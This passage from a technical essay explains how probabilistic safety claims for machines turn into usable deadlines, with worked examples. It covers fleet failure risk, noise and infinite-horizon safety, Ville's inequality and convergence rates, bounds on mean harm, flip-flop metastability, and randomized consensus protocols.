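A limit guarantee is not necessary either. Suppose a brake stops the robot within half a second 999,999 times in a million and otherwise jams permanently. The probability that it ever stops the robot is less than 1, so it has no almost-sure guarantee, but it still meets a deadline claim with t = 0.5 seconds and δ = one in a million.

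For horizon claims, suppose a vehicle has a constant hazard rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its chance of failing by time T is 1 − e^(−λT), which tends to 1 as T grows, so it eventually fails with probability one. If it runs ten hours a day for ten years, or 36,500 hours, its chance of failing in that time is 0.36%. At the same rate of use, the average time to failure is about 2,700 years, far longer than the vehicle will be in service.

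The figures are different for anyone responsible for many such vehicles. The table assumes a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and ten hours of use a day. Its last column also assumes that failures are independent.

| Exposure | Vehicle-hours | Expected number of vehicles that fail | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, one year | 3,650 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| One vehicle, ten years | 36,500 | 0.0036 | 0.36% |
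| 10,000 vehicles, one day | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 vehicles, one year | 36.5 million | 3.6 | 97% |
| 10,000 vehicles, ten years | 365 million | 36 | All but certain |

The expected numbers hold whether or not the failures are independent, but the last column assumes independence. Suppose there is a 0.36% chance that all 10,000 vehicles share a software flaw that would make every one of them fail within the ten years. Each vehicle's risk is still 0.36%, and the expected number of failures is still 36. But the chance of any failure in the fleet is only 0.36%, and if the flaw is present, all 10,000 vehicles fail.

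If failures are independent, keeping the chance of any failure in the fleet over ten years to 1% or less would require a hazard rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, some 3,600 times lower. A safety case that limits P(σ ≤ T) should therefore state whether T is the life of one vehicle or the combined hours of the fleet.

Some models of real machines have a nearly constant hazard rate. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) point out that a legged robot on many kinds of random terrain is guaranteed to fall eventually but may walk for a long time first. One of their models is a rimless wheel with eight spokes, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke over ground whose slope varies randomly around 8 degrees. They divided the wheel's possible speeds into 250 values, added a "failed" state from which it cannot recover, and calculated the chance of moving from each state to every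 other in one step.

The eigenvalues of that matrix of chances measure how fast different patterns in the wheel's behaviour die away. The largest is 1 and belongs to the failed state, where every wheel ends up. The next largest, 0.999998446, is the chance that a wheel still rolling survives one more step once its starting speed has almost no effect. That effect falls by about half at each step, so the hazard rate soon becomes nearly constant. A wheel survives about 643,600 steps on average, and its chance of failing in the next 1,000 is about 0.16%, which may be good enough for a delivery round of that length.

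### When does total risk stay finite?

A hazard rate that falls as a system improves may or may not fall fast enough to leave a chance of no failure ever. For a row of independent coins, the border lay between chances with a finite total and chances with an infinite one, and the reason lies in the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas. Let pₙ be the probability of a harmful event on trip n. If the pₙ add up to a finite total, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The proof takes one line, because the chance of at least one event from trip N onwards is at most

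p_N + p_(N+1) + p_(N+2) + …

and what remains of a finite sum shrinks to zero. The events need not be independent. This is also one of the few places where a limit argument produces a usable number, as anyone who can put an upper bound on that remainder has a value for N.

The other lemma covers totals that grow without limit. If the events are independent and the pₙ add up to infinity, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of no event between trips m and M is at most

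e^( −(p_m + … + p_M) )

and this tends to zero as M grows, however late the start m. Independence matters here. In the machine that shows heads when U ≤ 1/n, the chances add up to infinity and heads still stops for good. The number of heads is then finite with probability one although its expected value is infinite, so even a guarantee that harmful events will stop can leave the expected number of them unlimited.

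For a system with a changing hazard rate, write Λ(T) for the rate added up from time 0 to time T. The chance of a failure by then is

P( σ ≤ T ) = 1 − e^(−Λ(T))

If Λ(T) levels off, the system has a positive chance of never failing. If it grows without limit, failure is almost sure.

This border has little to do with the risk over a working life. Suppose that vehicles A and B both start with a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and improve with experience. After t hours, the rate is 10⁻⁷/(1 + t/10,000) for A and 10⁻⁷/(1 + t/10,000)² for B. A's total hazard grows without limit, so A eventually fails with probability one, but its chance of having failed reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰⁵ hours. B's total hazard levels off at 0.001, so the chance that B ever fails is about 0.1%. Over a working life of 36,500 hours, A's risk is 0.15%, about twice B's risk of 0.08%.

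Another vehicle, C, has a 10% chance of crashing in its first week and never crashes after that. A buyer who compared risks over all time would prefer C (10%) to A (100%), even though C is about 65 times as likely as A to crash within ten years.

### Noise and safety for ever

For most physical machines, there is a further reason why the risk over all time is a poor guide. Engineers often model wind, bumps and sensor errors as normally distributed noise, which has no maximum size. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, note that a system with unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded safe region with probability one, because sooner or later a single disturbance is big enough to throw it out. If the chance of such a disturbance is at least p from every position in the region, the chance of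 surviving n steps is at most

(1 − p)ⁿ

which tends to zero for any p above zero.

A hypothetical robot walks along a ledge one metre wide. At each step a random sideways kick, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, moves it off the centre line, and a perfect controller puts it back before the next step. It falls only if a kick exceeds 50 centimetres, or five standard deviations, which has a probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The robot is certain to fall eventually, after 1.7 million steps on average. If the ledge is 10 centimetres wider on each side, the robot is still certain to fall, but the average rises to about 500 million steps. The probability of a fall over all time is 1 on both ledges, so it doesn't reflect this nearly 300-fold improvement. Researchers in this field therefore tend to work with a fixed number of steps, as *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*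 (2023) explains.

There are some exceptions under unbounded noise. For example, the noise might fade as the robot approaches its dock and vanish when it gets there. The dock would then be an *absorbing set*, a group of states that the system, once inside, leaves with probability zero. Tkachev and Abate (2012) show in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* that if the safe region is closed and bounded and the system's behaviour varies continuously with its position, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting point if and only if the region contains no absorbing set. When there is no absorbing set, the probability of staying safe for n steps also shrinks at least geometrically as n grows.

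Tkachev and Abate show how fragile a claim about all time can be. Their example starts with a system that stays safe for ever with probability one, then adds a tiny probability η, at each step, of a jump to a random place that may lie outside the safe region. For any η above zero, the chance of staying safe for ever drops from 1 to 0. A horizon claim is far less fragile, because over T steps the same change lowers the chance of staying safe by at most ηT. If η is 10⁻¹² and T is a million steps, the loss is at most one in a million. No engineer can show that a model is accurate to within one part in a trillion, let alone exact, so a probability that changes this abruptly is hard to defend in a safety case.

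Zhi and colleagues built a tool that first looks for a mathematical certificate that the system is almost-surely safe. If that fails, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system stays safe forever. If the lower bound is below the user's threshold, it computes bounds for a fixed number of steps instead. A lower bound of zero does not necessarily mean that failure is certain, because the certificate behind it may be poor, but it gives the user no guarantee to put in a safety case.

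The pessimism may come from using a normal distribution, which puts no limit on the size of a kick, whereas real gusts of wind have a maximum strength. On the original ledge, the robot never falls if no kick can exceed 40 centimetres, but it almost surely falls eventually if kicks can reach 60 centimetres, however rare the largest ones are. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It applies to systems with continuous dynamics and independent disturbances from a known, bounded range, every part of which has some probability. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever, from at least one starting point, if and only if the safe region contains a *robust invariant set*, which is a set of states that no sequence of disturbances within the range can force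 the system to leave.

Bounded noise alone therefore does not rule out failure with probability one. Byl and Tedrake limit the slopes in their simulation to within 10 degrees of the average, and their wheel still fails with probability one.

When a robust invariant set exists, Wu and colleagues use it to reduce a claim about all time to one about a finite time. They first compute the set from the dynamics and the range of the disturbances. They then use samples of the disturbances to certify, at a stated level of confidence, that the system will probably reach the set within a fixed number of steps and stay safe on the way. Once in the set, the system remains safe as long as the disturbances stay within their range, so they only need to bound the probability that it arrives safely by the deadline.

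## When does a convergence theorem yield a time?

Almost-sure convergence implies that for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a step N after which the error stays within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Many convergence proofs do not give a *rate of convergence*, the function that determines N from ε and δ. To find one, an engineer usually needs an assumption about how fast the error falls on average, and an inequality that turns a low average error into a bound on the probability that the error exceeds ε at any later step.

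### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality does this for a single step. If a quantity X is never negative, then for any level a above zero

P( X ≥ a ) ≤ E[X] / a

An error that averages one millimetre therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being a centimetre or more at any given step. Bounding the error over all steps together is harder, as an example in *On Quantitative Convergence for Stochastic Processes* (Neri and Powell, 2024) shows. A machine draws one random number between 0 and 1 and then runs a series of rounds. In round k it divides the range into k equal parts and checks one part per step, showing k if the part contains the number and 0 otherwise. The value at each step averages 1, so the chance of a value of 100 or more at any given step is at most 1 in 100. Yet round k always shows the value k once, so a value of 100 or more is certain to appear in round 100 and in every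 later round.

A *supermartingale* cannot do this if it is never negative. It is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than the present value. A gambler's fortune is an example if no bet in the casino favours her, and it never goes below zero if the casino gives no credit. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that any nonnegative supermartingale U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on satisfies

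P( Uₙ ≥ a for some n ) ≤ E[U₀] / a

A gambler who starts with £1 therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching £100, however long she plays and however she varies her stakes.

*SCARCE* (2026) writes out the short proof. Suppose that the gambler leaves the casino as soon as she holds a or more, and that her fortune stays frozen from then on. The frozen fortune is still a supermartingale, because at each step it either stays where it is or moves as it did before. Its expected value after N steps is therefore at most E[U₀]. It is at least a if she has reached her target by then, and at least zero if she has not, so

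E[U₀] ≥ a × P( Uₙ ≥ a for some n ≤ N )

Dividing by a and letting N grow gives the result. The count can also begin at a later step m, with E[Uₘ] in place of E[U₀].

### An error that shrinks by 1% a step

Suppose that a robot estimates its own position with an error of Xₙ metres at step n, starting from X₀ = 1. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the expected error after the next step is at most 99% of the present one:

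E[ Xₙ₊₁ | the past ] ≤ 0.99 Xₙ

The error is then a supermartingale, and its expected value after N steps is at most 0.99^N. Ville's inequality, started at step N, gives

P( Xₙ ≥ 0.01 for some n ≥ N ) ≤ 0.99^N / 0.01 = 100 × 0.99^N

This falls to one in a million at N = 1,833, or after about three minutes at ten steps a second. Except with that probability, the error stays below a centimetre from then on. Each further tenfold cut in δ requires only 229 more steps, whereas it multiplied the wait by a hundred for the robot that wandered home at random along a corridor.

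"Whatever has happened so far" is a strong condition. If the makers know only that the overall average falls by 1% a step, they can still add up Markov's bounds for all the steps from N onwards. The total is 10,000 × 0.99^N, which reaches one in a million at step 2,292. This sum is finite because the averages shrink geometrically. If they shrink only like 1/n, as in the earlier row of bent coins where heads never stops for good, the sum is infinite and gives no bound. For a supermartingale with the same averages, Ville's inequality would still give a bound of 1/(aN). The coins are not a supermartingale, because after a toss of tails, with value 0, the expected value of the next toss is above 0.

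### Convergence without a rate

Joseph Doob proved that every nonnegative supermartingale converges almost surely, even if its average does not shrink by a fixed proportion at each step. No single convergence rate holds for all of them. For example, a deterministic sequence that equals 1 until step M and 0 afterward is a nonnegative supermartingale, and M can be larger than any proposed bound N.

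Even a fully specified sequence can converge at a rate that no computer can calculate. Ernst Specker found the first such sequences in 1949. To build one, number all computer programs from 1. At step n, run the first n programs for n operations each, and let sₙ be 1 minus the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every program k that has stopped. A computer can calculate each sₙ. The sequence never rises and never goes below 0, so it converges. Suppose a computer could also calculate, for each k, a step N (at least k) after which the sequence moves by less than 2⁻ᵏ. If program k had not stopped by step N, it could never stop, because stopping would lower the sequence by 2⁻ᵏ. The computer could therefore tell whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Neri and Powell point out that any such sequence is also a supermartingale, so no general method can compute rates for supermartingales.

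They obtain a weaker kind of bound instead, based on *metastability*. Suppose a sequence starts at 1, never rises and never goes below 0. If time is divided into windows of any length, the sequence can drop by 0.1 or more in at most ten of them, so it must drop by less than 0.1 in at least one of the first eleven. This is true even of Specker's sequence. The bound limits the wait for such a window, but it doesn't determine which of the eleven it will be or rule out drops of 0.1 or more in later windows.

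For a supermartingale, the argument starts from Doob's limit on how often, on average, the process can climb from one level to a higher one. The chances of such a crossing in separate windows add up to no more than this average number, so only a limited number of windows can have a high chance. The result is that if the process is never negative and its expected starting value is below K, where K is more than 1, then at least one of roughly the first

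c × ( K / δε )²

windows has a chance below δ that the process moves by ε or more within it. Neri and Powell (2024), in *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, put the constant c at no more than 200. For a process that starts at 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that comes to about two million windows. If each window lasts a minute, a stable one occurs within 3.8 years. With δ at one in a million, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶ minutes, which is longer than the age of the universe.

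This would give an assessor little useful evidence about a particular robot. Nobody knows in advance which minute will be stable, so the makers cannot schedule the risky work for it. A stable window may also be a bad one, since a position error that stays at 80 centimetres for a minute counts as stable. The bound has some value over a very long life. It holds for any choice of windows, even one made up only of unstable windows, so no more than about two million minutes can be unstable in total (with ε and δ both at 0.1). In 20 million minutes of operation, or 38 years, at least nine minutes in ten would therefore be stable, but few safety cases need a statement of that form.

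### What a full rate requires

Most convergence proofs for learning algorithms use a relative of Doob's theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Suppose that a robot adjusts a control setting by trial and error, and let Xₙ be the squared distance between its setting at step n and the best one. The theorem applies if

E[ Xₙ₊₁ | the past ] ≤ (1 + Aₙ) Xₙ − Bₙ + Cₙ

where none of the terms is ever negative. Bₙ is the progress expected at step n, Cₙ is added noise, and Aₙ is noise in proportion to the distance still to go. If the Aₙ and the Cₙ each have a finite total with probability one, then almost surely Xₙ converges and the Bₙ have a finite total too. The limit need not be zero. A robot that makes no progress and suffers no noise satisfies the theorem by leaving its setting where it started.

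*An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes* (Neri, Pischke and Powell, 2025, revised May 2026) shows what must be added to get a full rate. The paper writes the progress Bₙ as uₙVₙ, where uₙ is the size of the adjustment at step n and Vₙ measures how much there is to gain from adjusting, such as the steepness of the slope towards the best setting. It also takes the proportional noise at each step to be a fixed number aₙ. The theorem needs the following inputs.

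| Input | Requirement |
|---|---|
| L | The expected starting error is below L |
| K | The product (1 + a₀)(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)… is below K |
| M | The expected total of the added noise Cₙ is below M |
| χ(ε) | A step from which the added noise still to come is below ε in expectation |
| θ(k, b) | A step by which the adjustments from step k onwards add up to at least b |
| τ(ε) | If the expected value of Vₙ is below τ(ε), the expected error Xₙ is below ε |

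The function τ is the *regularity modulus*. In the simplest version of the theorem, the output is

N = θ( χ(ε′), K(L + M) / τ(ε′) ), where ε′ = δε / 2K

and the guarantee is that

P( Xₙ ≥ ε for some n ≥ N ) < δ

The expected progress over all time can't exceed K(L + M), which is roughly the starting error plus all the noise. Between steps χ(ε′) and N the adjustments add up to K(L + M)/τ(ε′), so the expected value of Vₙ must be below τ(ε′) at some step in between, because otherwise the progress would exceed that limit. At that step, the expected error is below ε′ by the regularity modulus, and the expected remaining noise is also below ε′. After rescaling, the error plus the remaining noise is a supermartingale with an expected value below 2ε′, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches ε/K is below 2ε′K/ε, which equals δ.

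Long plateaus make the regularity modulus τ(ε) tiny and the bound on the waiting time enormous. For example, on a landscape with a steep bowl in the middle of a nearly flat plain, the slope is tiny far from the best setting as well as close to it. If the slope vanishes in two separate places, no modulus exists, because Vₙ can be zero far from the target. Assuming that a modulus exists is also hard to avoid. Neri and colleagues cite a result for deterministic algorithms in which a uniform rate of convergence itself yields such a modulus.

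A general theorem gives cautious bounds. In the position-error example, the adjustment is 0.01 at every step, Vₙ is the error itself, τ(ε) is ε, and there is no noise. The general formula then gives an N of about 2 × 10¹⁰, while using Ville's inequality directly gave 1,833. Neri and colleagues also prove a version with a faster rate for cases where τ(ε) is proportional to ε and the noise fades quickly. For example, the adjustments might be 2/(n + 2), with noise that averages at most 1/(n + 2)², an expected starting error of at most 1, and Vₙ again equal to the error. The chance of an error of 0.01 or more at any time from step n onwards is then at most about 400/(n + 2). The times in the table assume ten steps a second.

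| What the makers can show | Wait for δ = 1 in 1,000 | Wait for δ = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The expected error falls by 1% a step, whatever the past (Ville) | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Shrinking adjustments and fading noise (faster version) | 11 hours | 15 months |
| The same 1% fall, through the general formula | 23 days | 63 years |
| Only that the error is a nonnegative supermartingale | No bound | No bound |

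The theorem can yield a time even when the average error does not shrink. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at each step either doubles or drops to zero, with equal probability. Its average stays at 1, although the chance that it is still above zero after 20 steps is less than one in a million. The full version of the theorem covers such cases by averaging a function of the error that grows more slowly than the error itself. The square root works here because its average falls by 29% a step. Applying Ville's inequality to the square root shows that the quantity stays below 0.01 from step 47 onwards, except with probability at most one in a million.

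If the makers cannot show that the error stays small, they may still be able to show that it becomes small at least once. In *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, Neri and Powell derive a deadline for this. Suppose that the adjustments have a constant size u, that Vₙ is at least m(ε) whenever the error is ε or more, and that the expected total progress is at most D. If the error stayed at ε or above for t steps, the progress would be at least t × u × m(ε), and by Markov's inequality the chance of this is at most

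D / ( t × u × m(ε) )

Setting this equal to δ gives t, which makes the result a deadline claim. The claim is useful if the robot can recognise a good setting when it finds one, because it can then stop adjusting and keep that setting. If it can't, it may move away from the good setting at the next step without anyone noticing.

### A rate that takes too long

If each test trial fails independently with probability p, the strong law of large numbers guarantees that the fraction of failures in n trials converges to p almost surely as n goes to infinity. Because each trial is scored 0 or 1, a short proof using Ville's inequality also gives a rate of convergence.

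Let Sₙ be the number of failures in n trials. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that if X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p, the expected value of exp( s(X − p) ) is at most exp( s²/8 ) for any s. It follows that

Lₙ = exp( s(Sₙ − np) − s²n/8 )

is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. Now set s = 4ε. If after m trials the fraction of failures exceeds p by ε or more, then Lₘ is at least exp(2mε²), which for any m ≥ n is at least exp(2nε²). By Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers fractions that are too low, so

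P( |Sₘ/m − p| ≥ ε for some m ≥ n ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the same bound only when m = n. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) derives this bound and many other classical ones from Ville's inequality, which also underlies confidence sequences (estimates that stay valid no matter how often the tester looks at the data).

For a tolerance of 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, the formula requires about 73,000 trials, which is practical for many tests. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ it requires

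ln(2,000,000) / ( 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ ) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ trials

An assessor might want to check the European Union's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour to within a tenth of its value, a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. If each hour of driving counts as one trial, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each run ten hours a day would need about two billion years to complete enough trials.

Part of this requirement is unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a 0-or-1 outcome can have, and rare events have a far smaller one. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and reduces the requirement to about 3 × 10¹⁰ trials when p is around 10⁻⁷. The same fleet would still need about 800 years, and the assessor would have to know beforehand that p is about that small, which is roughly what the test was meant to establish. Both calculations give a correct rate, but no manufacturer could run enough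 trials to establish the figure by counting.

### Averages with no limit on the worst case

Hoeffding's inequality requires an outcome with a known range. Limits on harm often concern quantities with no known range, such as the average cost of damage per trip. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that a finite sample may not give a useful bound for such quantities.

Suppose a delivery robot has made 1,000 trips without damage, and its makers want an upper limit on the average cost per trip. A second robot has a one in a million chance on each trip of an accident that costs £1 billion. Its average cost is £1,000 per trip, but it has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an accident. If a statistical method gives a limit below £1,000 after every clean record, it will be wrong about the second robot at least 99.9% of the time. The same argument works for a limit of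 £1 million per trip if the accident costs more. So a method that is valid for every possible distribution of costs cannot reliably give any finite limit after a clean record.

The general proof uses the same mixture. It starts with any distribution and any number y, then adds a tiny probability of a value so extreme that the mean becomes y. A sample of fixed size will almost certainly miss the extreme value, so the method's interval must allow for y. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the consequence for quantities that are unbounded in both directions. If an interval contains the true mean with 95% probability for every distribution that has a mean, it must also contain any other given number with at least 95% probability.

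Knowing that costs are never negative helps put a lower limit on the average cost, but not the upper limit that a safety case needs. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) identifies nonnegativity as the restriction that makes its tests of a mean possible, even when the variance is infinite. Large observed costs can be evidence that the average is high because, by Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity is rarely many times larger than its mean. But small observed costs are not evidence that the average is low, as the two robots show, and Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out to prove that no useful upper limit exists in that case.

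Statisticians therefore restrict the tails of the distribution. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs valid intervals for finite samples by assuming limits on the distribution's moments, such as its variance. Weaker assumptions require more data. According to *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026), if the assumption limits only the moment of order 1 + β, with β between 0 and 1, the width of a valid interval can't in general shrink faster than n^(−β/(1+β)). With a limit on the variance, β is 1, and an interval a tenth as wide requires 100 times the data. This rises to 1,000 times when β is 0.5 and 10¹¹ times when β is 0.1. The makers can't check the assumption from the same test record, because a rare accident large enough to raise the average unnoticed will also raise the variance unnoticed.

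Bahadur and Savage's result does not affect estimates of a probability such as P( σ ≤ T ), because a fall either happens or doesn't, so the outcome is 0 or 1 and its range is known. The result does affect limits on expected harm, including deaths per hour. For those limits, the missing restriction has to come from outside the data, for example from the number of people a vehicle can carry and the number it could hit. If the worst possible accident would cause 50 deaths, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, but it requires 50², or 2,500, times as many trials.

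## How do circuits and networks that settle only with probability one meet deadlines?

Engineers have relied for decades on processes that finish with probability one but have no fixed finishing time. These processes can still meet deadlines, because the chance that one is still running falls by a constant factor with each unit of waiting. The factor comes from physics when a circuit reads an outside signal, and from coin tosses when computers have to agree or a network recovers from faults.

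### A circuit that hesitates

A *flip-flop* is a circuit that stores one bit. At each clock tick it reads its input and holds the value, 0 or 1, until the next tick. A signal from a device that does not share the clock, such as a sensor, may change just as the clock ticks, which can leave the flip-flop at a voltage about halfway between 0 and 1. Engineers call this state *metastable* (the word had other meanings for sequences and walking machines). Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a ball resting on top of a hump on a mini-golf course. The slightest disturbance will send the ball down one side or the other, but nobody can predict which.

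Better design cannot remove the problem entirely. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that no device can be certain to make a discrete choice from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The name comes from a fable about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay.

Lamport's main example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross or wait. The train arrives at time 0. A driver who reaches the crossing long before then is past the track at time 0, and one who reaches it afterwards has not yet reached the track at time 0. If the car's position at time 0 depends continuously on when the driver arrived, some arrival times in between put the car on the track when the train arrives. Because the track has width, there is a range of such times.

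Having the driver stop when undecided, as people often suggest, doesn't solve the problem, because he would then have to decide whether he is undecided, which is another discrete choice. Noise doesn't help either. Random vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but they are as likely to keep a falling ball up as to knock a balanced one off.

The argument depends on continuity, and Lamport accepts that no experiment could confirm that a decision time is unbounded. In practice, a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. He thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason.

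A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can always avoid a crash by slowing down according to how directly he is heading for it and stopping before he hits it. He may then sit there for a long time without choosing left or right. This works because the car's possible positions can curve around the tree, whereas every route over the crossing includes the track.

### How long to wait

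Once a flip-flop is metastable, the voltage difference between its two internal points grows from its starting value V₀ as V₀e^(t/τ). Here τ is a time constant of the circuit, not the random time in a deadline claim. The flip-flop has settled when the difference reaches some level V₁, which takes a time of

τ × ln( V₁ / V₀ )

If V₀ were exactly zero the flip-flop would never settle, but this has probability zero. If all values of V₀ up to V₁ are equally likely, the flip-flop is still undecided at time t only when V₀ is below V₁e^(−t/τ), so

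P( still undecided after t ) = e^(−t/τ)

This is a full rate of convergence, and a fast one. To get a failure rate, the designer multiplies it by the rate at which the flip-flop becomes metastable. That rate is T_w × f_c × f_d, where f_c is the number of clock ticks per second, f_d the number of data changes per second, and T_w the length of the short window around each tick in which a change causes trouble. The mean time between failures is therefore

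e^(t/τ) / ( T_w × f_c × f_d )

If T_w is 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the clock runs at 1 GHz and the data changes 100 million times a second, the flip-flop becomes metastable two million times a second. The table shows how often it is still metastable when the next circuit reads it.

| Wait | Mean time between failures, τ = 20 ps | Mean time between failures, τ = 40 ps |
|---|---|---|
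| 0.5 nanoseconds | 10 hours | 0.13 seconds |
| 1 nanosecond | 82 million years | 10 hours |
| 2 nanoseconds | 4 × 10²⁹ years | 82 million years |

A mean of 82 million years between failures is a hazard rate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per hour, far below the 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation guidance allows for a catastrophic failure condition. Designers usually give a circuit time to settle by adding a *synchroniser*, which in its simplest form is two flip-flops in a row. The second flip-flop reads the output of the first after one clock tick, which at 1 GHz gives the first almost a full nanosecond to settle.

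Ginosar notes that the mean time between failures falls roughly in proportion to the number of synchronisers. If a million vehicles each had 1,000 synchronisers in constant use, one would fail somewhere in the fleet about every 30 days. Waiting another 0.2 nanoseconds would increase that interval to about 1,800 years.

The result depends heavily on τ, which engineers can measure. Kinniment (2009) shows how to read τ from a histogram of settling times with a logarithmic vertical axis, where the tail is a straight line with slope −1/τ. At two million events a second, a day of testing produces about 1.7 × 10¹¹ events, enough to follow the line out to roughly 26τ, or 0.52 nanoseconds. The figure for a full nanosecond is an extrapolation, but a credible one because the straight line follows from the physics of the circuit, although Ginosar warns that in some circuits it bends a little.

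The engineers' measurement is valid only for the conditions they tested. According to Ginosar, a low supply voltage or an extreme temperature can raise τ by several orders of magnitude. In his example of a chip under such stress, two flip-flops in a row fail every minute or two, three fail about once a month, and four run for over 1,000 years between failures. *Variability of Multistage Synchronizers* (Beer, Cox and colleagues, 2014) separates the circuit's constants from its conditions of use, because the people who know the constants often work for a different organisation from those who know the conditions.

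The formula also assumes that data changes arrive at random moments. Kinniment points out that inputs can be "malicious" and cause metastability every time. In the example, metastability would then occur 50 times as often as the formula assumes, even if the changes were spread evenly over the window. Changes aimed at the balance point would be worse. Lamport says a test circuit designed to find such points can make a device hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

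### Agreement among computers

Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose power supply blew up in pre-launch tests. Its designers had sent the same signal through two synchronisers in parallel. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, which turned on too many units at once. Separate parts of a machine may therefore need to settle on the same value, as well as in time.

Computers in a network have the same problem when they must agree on one value, such as whether to record a transaction in every copy of a database. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied networks in which every message arrives eventually but may take arbitrarily long. The computers cannot use clocks or timeouts, so they cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network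 if even one computer might crash.

In the proof, a state is *bivalent* if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. Suppose no starting state were bivalent. Changing the computers' initial values one at a time can turn a starting state that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, so at some point changing a single computer's value must switch the outcome. But if that computer crashes before it sends anything, the others never receive its value and will decide the same way in both cases. So some starting state must be bivalent.

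Next, Fischer and colleagues show that from any bivalent state the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be in a bivalent state. Otherwise some step by a single computer would settle the outcome, and if that computer crashed just before the step, the others could not safely decide. Repeating these deliveries gives an endless run in which every message arrives and no computer crashes, yet none ever decides. The chain of starting values serves much the same purpose as the continuous range of arrival times in Lamport's argument.

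The result, first presented in March 1983, leaves open whether a protocol can reach a decision with probability one. *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) showed that a protocol can if the computers toss coins. Suppose at most t of N computers crash, where t is less than N/2. Each computer starts with a preferred value and repeats two steps.

1. It sends its preference to everyone and waits for N − t preferences. If more than N/2 of them are for the same value v, it sends everyone a proposal of v. Otherwise it sends a blank.
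2. It waits for N − t of these second messages. If at least one proposes v, it adopts v as its preference, and if more than t do, it decides on v. If all are blank, it tosses a coin to choose its new preference.

Two values can't both have a majority, so all proposals in one round are for the same value. If one computer sees more than t proposals of v, every other computer sees at least one of them, because it misses at most t messages. All the computers then prefer v in the next round and decide on it, so disagreement is impossible. Aspnes explains in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* that any disagreement would occur after finitely many coin tosses and so would have a positive probability. The coin tosses weaken the guarantee that the computers eventually decide (liveness) but not the guarantee that they agree (safety).

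If no computer decides, the protocol continues until the tosses match. When message delays do not depend on the messages' contents, the chance of a match in each round with N computers is at least 1 in 2^(N−1), whatever happened before. This bound is 1 in 16 for five computers and about 1 in a million for 21. If delays may depend on everything so far, including earlier tosses, the proof is much harder. Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) credits Marcos Aguilera and Sam Toueg with an upper bound on the expected time that grows like 2^(2N).

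A *shared coin*, which shows every computer the same result, removes this dependence on N. In Rabin's *Byzantine Generals* (1983), a trusted dealer tosses the coins in advance and splits each result into pieces so that no group of t or fewer computers can reconstruct it. In each round the computers exchange values, and each counts the votes for the most common value. The coin then selects one of two thresholds that the count must reach. Faulty computers may send false values to push some counts above a threshold and leave others below it, but they must do so before they can learn which threshold will apply. If fewer than a tenth of the computers are faulty, the rest reach agreement in each round with probability at least 1/2. The chance that they have not agreed after R rounds is therefore at most 1/2^R.

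The table shows the number of rounds needed to reduce the chance of continued disagreement to one in a million, assuming four milliseconds per round.

| Coin | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coins, 5 computers | 215 | 0.9 seconds |
| Separate coins, 21 computers | 14.5 million | 16 hours |
| Shared coin, any number of computers | 20 | 80 milliseconds |

Designers can't simply add a shared coin to an existing protocol. Aguilera and Toueg found that adding one to Ben-Or's algorithm may prevent it from ever finishing.

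Rabin gives two versions of his method. One always stops after a fixed number of rounds, R, and leaves the computers in disagreement with probability at most 1/2^R. The other never ends in disagreement and takes four rounds on average, but has no fixed limit on the number of rounds. An engineer with a hard deadline must therefore choose between a small risk of inconsistent answers and a small risk of no answer in time.

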